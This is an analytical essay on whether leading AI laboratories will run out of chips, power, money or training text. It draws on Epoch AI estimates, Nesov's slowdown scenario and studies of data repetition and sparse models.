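The number of runnable systems matters most once human-level AI exists. Before then, it matters more how much hardware the leading laboratories could still take over in order to build it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave figures for five laboratories, counting everything they used for research, training and inference:

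| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Their share of all running chips depends on how long buyers take to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running, and the three companies used 22 percent of them. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the three used 30 percent. Adding Google DeepMind and Meta raises the share to 38 percent with a one-quarter delay or 51 percent with a two-quarter delay.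 The estimates for those two have wide ranges because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI, cloud customers and other products.

The remaining chips are already in use, so a laboratory that wants them has to outbid someone else. They rank posts in Instagram feeds, serve cloud customers and smaller developers, and run models for images, biology and robotics. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But that deal moved chips between two of the five laboratories, so it didn't draw on the rest of the world's supply.

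AI labs could also move more of their own chips to large training runs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At 40 percent of its rated speed, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three and a half months, about 13 times as much as Grok 4 took. Under the same assumptions, all the AI chips then operating in the world could have done about 120 times as much as Grok 4 took.

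Neither is practical, because the chips are spread across many sites with slow links between them, and a company can't stop serving all its customers and running experiments for months. A single large site is a better guide to how big a training run could be. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run five times the size of Grok 4's. Companies may already have used some of that room, as the leading ones have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025.

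### When would the reserve run out?

Epoch AI works through an example. OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. The formula given earlier for the life of a reserve puts it at 100 percent after

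ln 5 / (ln 4 − ln 3) = 5.6 years.

Supply has since grown more slowly than in the example. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This rate is for new chips, but growth in the installed stock will approach it if it persists. The following month, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page listed computing capacity as growing 2.6-fold a year.

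The same page shows Anthropic's spending on compute rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These growth rates are hard to convert from dollars to chips. AI chips have tended to give about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, which would make computing grow faster than spending, but the hourly price of renting a GPU also rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which roughly cancels the gain.

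| Laboratories | Share at end of 2025 | Their yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, original example | 20% | 4x | 3x | 5.6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, slower supply | 20% | 4x | 2.6x | 3.7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, slower supply and demand | 20% | 3x | 2.6x | 11.2 |
| All five laboratories, if all grew this fast | 38% | 4x | 2.6x | 2.2 |

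Under assumptions the evidence could support, the reserve could run out as early as the start of 2028 or as late as the end of the 2030s. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how fast the laboratories' computing power will grow. If it grows only slightly faster than the world's, the reserve will shrink slowly, but the laboratories' growth will already have slowed. If it keeps quadrupling, the reserve would run out between 2028 and 2031. Growth would have to slow before the laboratories' share reached 100 percent, because no company can outbid every other user of chips.

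Supply could also speed up again. The October estimate showed signs of further slowing in the additions, but they weren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

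### The shortage of 2026

Late in 2025 investors worried that AI companies were buying far more hardware than customers would use. By the following spring the worry was a shortage. Reed Albergotti of Semafor reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) that several frontier laboratories feared they had bought too little, either because demand rose faster than they expected or because they had failed to secure chips, electricity or data-centre leases in time. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free compute for other work. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and still found that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand. Part of that money paid for leases and power contracts for later years.

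Laboratories have an interest in describing demand as overwhelming, but prices also suggest that demand is high. Newman reports in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling, as expected for ageing chips, and then began to rise sharply. AI providers tightened their usage limits or stopped charging flat rates, and Anthropic's service failed unusually often. Newman attributes the shortage to agents, which can work for hours on one instruction. A software engineer running several at once may use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

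Most of this demand is for inference, so the shortage doesn't directly prevent anyone from training a larger model. A laboratory can still move chips from customers to training, but in 2026 it loses revenue that could have bought more chips. High rents also mean that other users are already competing for AI hardware, so taking over the roughly 60 percent of compute outside the five laboratories will be more expensive than you would expect from its size. There is very little overhang left in the sense that writers before 2020 had in mind, which was powerful hardware sitting unused for lack of good software.

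### How long it takes to add hardware

Shortages normally end when suppliers expand. In AI this takes longer the larger the expansion, and Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that the growing delay would slow compute growth by itself. They estimated the lead time, from planning a project to putting its result to use, at different levels of investment by one laboratory:

| Value of the laboratory's compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time in years |
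|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 |

Lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. This slows growth because cautious investors pay for one tenfold expansion at a time, and the longer each project takes, the longer they wait to learn whether the next is worth funding. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

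Lead times alone don't account for that five-year delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so at one extra year per tenfold increase, a single wait would add under two years. The rest comes from adding up the delays over successive rounds of investment, and it shrinks if investors fund each round before the previous one finishes. In one place, Edelman and Ho give eight extra months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and they accept that four months is plausible. They still expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because laboratories could give training a larger share of their compute.

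Spending had not slowed by late 2026. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget and more than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho extrapolated. Growth in the largest single sites has also sped up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study of more than 500 machines, attributed the 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute since 2010 mainly to larger clusters. Epoch AI reported at the time that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, and it now reports that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

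None of this tests the forecast at several hundred billion dollars, where it is most pessimistic and laboratories need new chip factories. xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days, while a data centre of that size usually takes one to two years, but nobody has shown that a chip factory can be built nearly that fast.

### Memory, power and money

AI chips combine logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory, and joining them takes specialised packaging plants. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI chip production in 2025 was limited by advanced packaging and memory, not by logic dies. Consistent with this, a commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimated that AI used 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips. If so, makers of phone and computer processors could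 in principle give up enough capacity for a ten- to twentyfold increase in AI logic. This capacity is the largest part of the 2022 reserve that AI had not yet used.

AI has much less room to take over memory production than logic production. Newman cites an analyst who expects AI to take most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 percent of it in 2027. Even if AI then took all the memory meant for new phones, laptops and ordinary servers, its supply would grow by only another 45 percent. AI's demand for memory is already making phones and laptops more expensive. If the forecast is about right, growth in AI hardware will soon depend on new memory plants, or on designs that need less memory per unit of arithmetic, years before AI runs out of logic production to take over.

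Electricity sets a softer limit. OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company internally forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5 times a year, down from three times, though better chips get more computing from each gigawatt. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, and data centres typically need about twice as much power as their chips.

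Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Meta expects its Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, no earlier than late 2029 or 2030. Even a country with plenty of land has few plots with permits and a big grid connection. Anthropic has dealt with this by leasing from five projects, run by several developers, that together provide 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment. Spreading out works well for inference but helps less with a single training run, whose chips need fast links to one another. Power may therefore cap the size of the largest run before it caps a company's total compute.

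Those five sites also show how a company can finance hardware that it can't buy with its own money. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, with $15.2 billion for the data centres and $34.5 billion for Google's TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money for the TPUs, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of that $30 billion, but wanted 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't support and which is repaid last.

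Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The case supports that for sums in the tens of billions, but it is weaker evidence about trillions, because most of the lending relied on Broadcom and Google, and large companies can guarantee only a limited amount of other borrowers' debt. According to a June 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow or draw down savings to increase their spending.

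Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep quadrupling theirs only if the world's total quadruples as well, and within a few years that would require implausible sums. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8 percent of today's world output. That might happen if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically, but it is very hard to see how it could happen otherwise.

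### The length of a training run

Developers have also scaled by letting training runs go on for longer, and they will soon have little reason to go further. A developer that wants to release a model on a given date has to decide how long before then to start. Starting T years ahead gives T years of computing, but on chips and algorithms that are T years out of date by the end. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work done is proportional to

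T · e^(−gT),

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses threefold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware for each dollar, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. Anyone who starts earlier loses to a rival who waits and starts with better tools.

Training runs for frontier language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If training compute has been growing fivefold a year, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold once runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up the difference with more chips, which would use up their share of the world's supply sooner.

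If algorithmic progress slowed to twofold a year, however, the same formula would give a best length of about 12 months. A general slowdown would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, which would slightly offset the slowdown. Developers can also add new chips during a run, which reduces the disadvantage of starting early.

### If spending stops growing

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* works out the harshest case, in which investors lose patience and the budget for the largest training systems stays flat. He begins with the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips and ran at 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The systems behind Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in 2024 had about 100,000 H100s. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer Blackwell chips in 2026 and run at 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP per second. That would be about 160 times as fast as the GPT-4 system,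 or growth of 3.55-fold a year.

Most of this growth comes from money. The 2024 systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion each, and Abilene was to cost $22 billion to $28 billion, so the budget grows about 2.35-fold a year. On that trend a system costs $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thinks is just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable by then. If the budget stops growing after 2028, training systems improve only as fast as a dollar buys more computing, about 1.4-fold a year. Between 2022 and 2028 they would have become about 2,000 times faster. Repeating that takes

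ln 2000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

so the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2050.

Commenters under the essay disputed the 1.4 figure. Nvidia makes very large profits on its chips, and one commenter expected competition to remove most of them, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov replied that even a 60 percent cut would shorten the 22 years by only 2.8, because the profit margin can be removed only once. If that happened before 2029, it would put more of the growth into this decade and make the following slowdown look sharper. A later comment put Nvidia's margin at only about a quarter of a data centre's cost, so removing it would save less than a year.

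The stronger objection is based on chip production rather than spending. A commenter attributed the growth in the largest training systems to better chips (1.35-fold a year), more production of AI chips (1.65-fold) and a rising share of that production going to one system (1.5-fold), which multiply to a little over 3.3-fold. When spending slows, the share stops rising, but factories keep expanding. If production grows 1.3-fold a year and chips improve 1.2-fold, compute still grows about 1.56-fold. Nesov reached almost the same figure by allowing for budgets that grow 1.1-fold a year, since the biggest companies of 2050 will probably be richer than today's, as today's are richer than those of the dot-com boom. This moved his date to about 2045. He doesn't expect growth to be this smooth, though, and pictures a crash in the early 2030s followed by a faster recovery from a lower level.

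Even 1.4-fold could be too high, according to another comment. Chips improve because companies spend heavily on designing them and on new manufacturing methods, and that money comes from chip sales. If sales stopped growing, research spending would stop growing too, and the improvements might dwindle. Nesov replied that the price of computing has kept falling even though engineers have changed their methods many times, and that it is too early to see what this decade's surge in spending will do. Neither side has much evidence, because chip sales have never grown this fast and then stopped growing.

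All of this depends on AI not earning enough to justify bigger budgets, which Nesov did not claim would happen. One commenter guessed that if AI stayed at about its 2025 level, the winning companies might each settle at about $100 billion of revenue a year. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $105 billion in annualised revenue, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). A flat budget from 2028 looks considerably less likely than it did when Nesov wrote.

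If funding continues, factory capacity will limit how fast AI compute grows. A laboratory that already uses most of the world's AI compute can grow only as fast as total capacity. If that grows 2.5-fold a year, a 2,000-fold increase would take the laboratory a little over eight years, compared with six at the pace of 2022 to 2028. Even the slower rate can continue only if someone keeps ordering memory plants and chip factories well ahead of demand, because an advanced chip factory begun at the end of 2026 would deliver its first large volumes around 2031.

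## Will training data run out before computing power does?

Developers with more computing power usually want more text as well, because a larger model gains little if it keeps learning from the same amount. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how fast the two should grow. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with

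L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This is the earlier scaling law with compute split into model size and data, and with E in place of L₀. Because the fitted exponents α and β are about equal, the cheapest way to lower the error is to increase N and D in the same proportion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Earlier advice was to use only 1.8 times as much text for ten times the compute. The Chinchilla rule, which increases model size and training text in equal proportion, calls for 3.2 times as much.

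Training compute is C = 6ND, so setting N = D/20 gives

D = √(20C/6).

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, should use 41 trillion tokens and a model with 2 trillion parameters. A run a hundred times larger needs ten times as much text. The rule minimises error for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model after training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run.

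### How much text exists

The standard estimate of the stock of public human-written text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated in 2024). They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index (about 250 billion) by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and divided by 4 bytes per token. For an upper bound, they estimated how much people post online each year (180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024) and added up the yearly totals.

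| Source | Median, trillion tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | none given |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | none given |

Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that, after removing duplicates, 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on. They multiplied that amount by three to five because models can learn from the same text more than once. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens at the point when training runs would use all of it. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the same work, gives about 300 trillion, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

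The largest training datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined that trend with a forecast based on compute and expected a single training run to use the whole effective stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028 and training compute of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the median date comes a year earlier, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. New writing hardly changes these dates because the stock grows by at most about 10 percent a year.

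The forecast still looks reasonable. Meta disclosed a dataset of 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, and datasets growing 2.4-fold a year from that size would reach 300 to 400 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, an annual report on the field, still cited the 2026 to 2032 range, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

The least certain step in estimating the supply of training text is adjusting for quality. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a strict filter that keeps only 2.4 percent of a 280-trillion-token crawl, or less than 7 trillion tokens. In their experiments, models did better with unfiltered text used once than with the strictly filtered text repeated 32 times. They expect a moderate filter to beat both. The amount of text that counts as usable therefore depends partly on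 how much more a developer needs.

### Why sparse models need more tokens

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Parts of each layer are split into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model can therefore have very many parameters but use only a small fraction of them on each token. Training compute depends on these active parameters.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 98 percent of the experts inactive. For a fixed amount of compute, the sparser models reached lower error. The best ones had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so each token took less compute and the same total compute could process more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reproduces this pattern in separate training runs. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts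 Transformers* (2026) reports that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts.

A developer who is short of text can make a model less sparse, though this takes more compute. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) finds that denser models keep their reasoning ability better when data is limited, while sparser ones do better when it is abundant.

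### Nesov's 400 trillion tokens

Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that sparse models could run short of text as early as 2026. He calculates the need in four steps:

1. OpenAI's Abilene site, running at 40 percent of its rated speed for three and a half months, performs 4 × 10^27 FLOP.
2. The best ratio for a dense model is now 40 tokens per parameter. Nesov takes this from Meta's report on Llama 3, whose largest version used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.
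3. A model that activates one expert in 32 needs six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one. He reads this factor off a chart by Abnar and colleagues.
4. Multiplying the two gives 240 tokens per active parameter, and √(240 × 4 × 10^27 / 6) is 400 trillion tokens.

The arithmetic is right, but each step depends on an assumption. The first assumes that OpenAI uses the whole site for one training run on text. The second assumes that a ratio measured on Meta's dataset holds for other data and for a run a hundred times larger. The third is the weakest, because it extrapolates from runs by Abnar and colleagues that used at most 10^21 FLOP, four million times less than the run Nesov has in mind. The fourth assumes that the two adjustments are independent. The table shows how much the ratio matters, including for the run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP that he thinks a $140 billion system could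 do in 2028.

| Tokens per active parameter | Basis | Tokens for 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Tokens for 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 40 | Llama 3 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 120 | One expert in 8 active | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 240 | One expert in 32 active | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The text needed grows with the square root of the ratio, so a twelvefold error in the ratio changes the text needed by a factor of only 3.5. Even at Chinchilla's ratio, the 2026 run needs almost three times as much text as Llama 4 Scout used. Nesov expects developers to make up most of the difference by repeating text. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply 200 trillion, and fourteen passes over 100 trillion would supply the 1,400 trillion needed for 2028, though he doubts that so many passes would work well.

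### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs (complete passes over the data). One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times and finished with only 0.5 percent higher error than the same model given 178 billion different tokens. They summarised the results as

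D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would do as much good. They put R\* at about 15. By this formula, Nesov's five passes over 40 trillion tokens are worth 180 trillion fresh tokens, less than half of what his 2026 model needs. The fourteen passes are worth about 970 trillion.

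Later experiments find that repetition stops helping sooner. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs that repeated text with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as new text. At up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes. At that rate, five passes are worth about as much as one pass over three times as much unique text, which is the low end of the allowance that Villalobos and colleagues made. At 300 tokens per parameter, the average fell to half after about ten passes. When the corpus stayed the same size and the model grew, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

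In one team's fitted model, extra compute eventually stops reducing error on a fixed corpus. For 500 million unique tokens, error is lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and using more compute makes the model worse. That run takes about 35 times the compute of a single pass at the Chinchilla ratio. If compute grows fourfold a year, repetition therefore extends scaling by about two and a half years after the unique text runs out. Muennighoff and colleagues found a much higher limit. With 100 million unique tokens, error kept falling until they had used about 7,000 times the single-pass compute. The two teams used different text and training settings, so it isn't clear which figure would apply to a frontier model.

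Repeating training data harms sparse models more than dense ones, which is a problem for Nesov's argument because sparse models need so many tokens. Jha and colleagues found that dense models with 80 million parameters could train on data repeated about eight times with little harm, while sparse models with the same number of active parameters began to suffer at four repetitions and did worse than the dense ones at 32. The damage depended on total parameters. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, let sparse models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions, though no remedy fully matched fresh text.

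Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) are still more pessimistic. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, they find that larger models benefit less from repeated data. Their formula implies that repetition could add at most about 14 percent to the effective text for a model with 2 trillion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. But their largest model had 600 million parameters, so this estimate extrapolates to a model more than 3,000 times larger. They also find that repetition helps less when there are more tokens per parameter, the opposite of what Chai and Xiong measured. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to inferring a token's value from a fitted curve, which turns small errors in the fit into large errors in the value. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements seem more reliable on this point, but they don't reach frontier scale either.

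Repeating some documents more than others can do more harm than repeating them all equally. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), only a tenth of the training tokens came from repeated documents. At the most harmful number of repeats, the largest model performed only as well as one trained without repeated documents on two-thirds of the compute.

### Synthetic text, video and paid writers

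AI models can also write their own training text in large quantities. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. One common method is to have a model rephrase existing web pages. Qin and colleagues cite one experiment in which rephrasing made training about three times faster, and another in which a mix with 30 percent rephrased text made it five to ten times faster.

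In their own experiments, paraphrasing beat repetition for small models with little data, but its benefit shrank quickly as models grew. They expect it to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more, though this too is an extrapolation. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters wrote all the paraphrases, and text from a frontier model might be considerably more useful, so these results are weak evidence against synthetic data at the scale that matters here.

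Synthetic text can also do harm. If each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, rare features of human writing disappear and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues review evidence that mixing in human text, or making the synthetic text more diverse, reduces the problem. Synthetic data has worked most clearly in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the output and discard mistakes. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. Reinforcement learning also uses such checks to turn compute into training signal without new human text. Essays and legal opinions are much harder to check automatically, and the evidence for synthetic data in those areas was mixed.

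Other kinds of data help to some extent. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding code could double the effective number of tokens, even for tasks in ordinary language. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites work in which good text in a second language partly made up for a shortage of text in the first.

By the estimates above, images and video together are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens, roughly three times the raw indexed web, but Villalobos and colleagues concluded that this wouldn't prevent a shortage. Video may also be harder to learn from than text. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that predicting the next video frame is much harder than predicting the next token, because a frame can vary in vastly more ways. Private messages and social media posts hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion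 tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy, and no single company has access to them all.

Paying people to write is possible but expensive. If 10 million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours every day, they would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Villalobos and colleagues dismissed this as uneconomical for general training text. The expense looks less unreasonable now that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, but the output would be only about 90 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of what Nesov's 2026 model needs. Paying experts makes more sense for small amounts of material that the web lacks.

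### Is there a data overhang?

People become fluent, and often expert, with far less text than any of these models. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would take in about 530 million words by age 20, or roughly 660 million tokens. Llama 4 Scout's dataset was about 60,000 times larger. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, existing text would be far more than enough, and there would be a data overhang instead of a shortage.

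One objection is that people don't learn from language alone. Children take in years of sights, sounds and physical experience before they can read, and a model that starts from text may need more of it to make up for lacking that experience. The comparison therefore shows that it's possible to reach human ability without reading trillions of words, but not how much more a better method could learn from text.

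Stronger evidence comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, who asked how well a developer could do with a fixed 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With standard methods, adding parameters or passes eventually made the models worse. They then made three changes:

- **Stronger regularisation.** They raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to about 30 times its usual level. Larger models then kept improving, towards a predicted error of 3.43 for a model of unlimited size.
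- **Ensembles.** They trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each already beat 3.43, and the predicted limit for many such models was 3.27.
- **Both together.** With unlimited model size and unlimited ensemble members, the predicted error was as low as standard methods would reach with 5.17 times as much data.

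The standard method already repeated its text, so this gain comes on top of any from repetition. The gain is an extrapolation to infinite compute, but much of the benefit remained in a practical form. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. In another test, on mathematical text, ensembles trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed the usual method trained on the full 73 billion.

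So there is at least a modest data overhang at small scale, and fairly ordinary techniques were enough to find it. Kim and colleagues predict that the gain will persist with larger datasets, though they started from 200,000 times less text than Llama 4 Scout used. Nobody yet knows how to get close to the 60,000-fold gain that the comparison with people suggests. A comment on *Slowdown After 2028* accepts that much more data isn't strictly necessary, but points out that doing without it depends on discovering new methods, which may not happen by 2027 or even 2035.

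### Which limit comes first?

Text runs out when training compute reaches 6D²/k, where D is the effective stock of tokens and k is the number of tokens per active parameter. Because D is squared, a method that gets five times as much from each token allows about 25 times as much compute. The table assumes an effective stock of 400 trillion tokens and fourfold annual growth in the largest run's compute, starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025.

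| Model and methods | Compute at which text runs out | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (240 tokens per parameter), current methods | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Start of 2027 |
| Dense (20 tokens per parameter), current methods | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | Late 2028 |
| Sparse, with the 5.17-fold gain | 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP | Mid-2029 |
| Dense, with the 5.17-fold gain | 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP | Early 2031 |

The leading laboratories could use up the world's remaining AI chips between 2028 and 2031 if they keep quadrupling their compute, and Nesov thinks budgets may stop growing after 2028. If his ratio for sparse models is right and methods don't improve, text runs out first for those models. For dense models at the Chinchilla ratio, the two limits arrive at about the same time. If the gains that Kim and colleagues found carry over to frontier models, hardware probably becomes the limit first for dense models, while for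 sparse models the two limits are too close to tell which comes first.

Running out of new text would slow progress but not stop it. Developers could still build larger models, train on the same text more times or accept poorer text, but each additional FLOP would reduce error by less. They can also move compute to reinforcement learning, which needs much less new text. The data limit is easier to relax than the hardware limit, because a better training recipe can spread within months, while a new chip factory takes four or five years. If hardware growth slows first, the supply of text will also last longer. One commenter expected compute to grow 1.56-fold a year after spending flattens. At that rate, training text would need to grow only 1.25-fold a year under the Chinchilla rule.

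## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning open new room for growth?

Developers who run short of new text can still use more compute in two ways. They can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they can let the finished model work longer on each problem. OpenAI used both methods for o1 (2024), its first reasoning model. Both methods started with so little compute that developers could multiply it many times without many more chips, so gains were fast at first. How long such gains can last depends on how much further developers can increase that compute before they need many more chips.

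### How a model learns from checked answers

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces a base model. In reinforcement learning, the base model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists answer checkers, compilers, software tests and proof checkers among the tools that can do the scoring. A second trained model can score work that can't be checked mechanically, though it can make mistakes.

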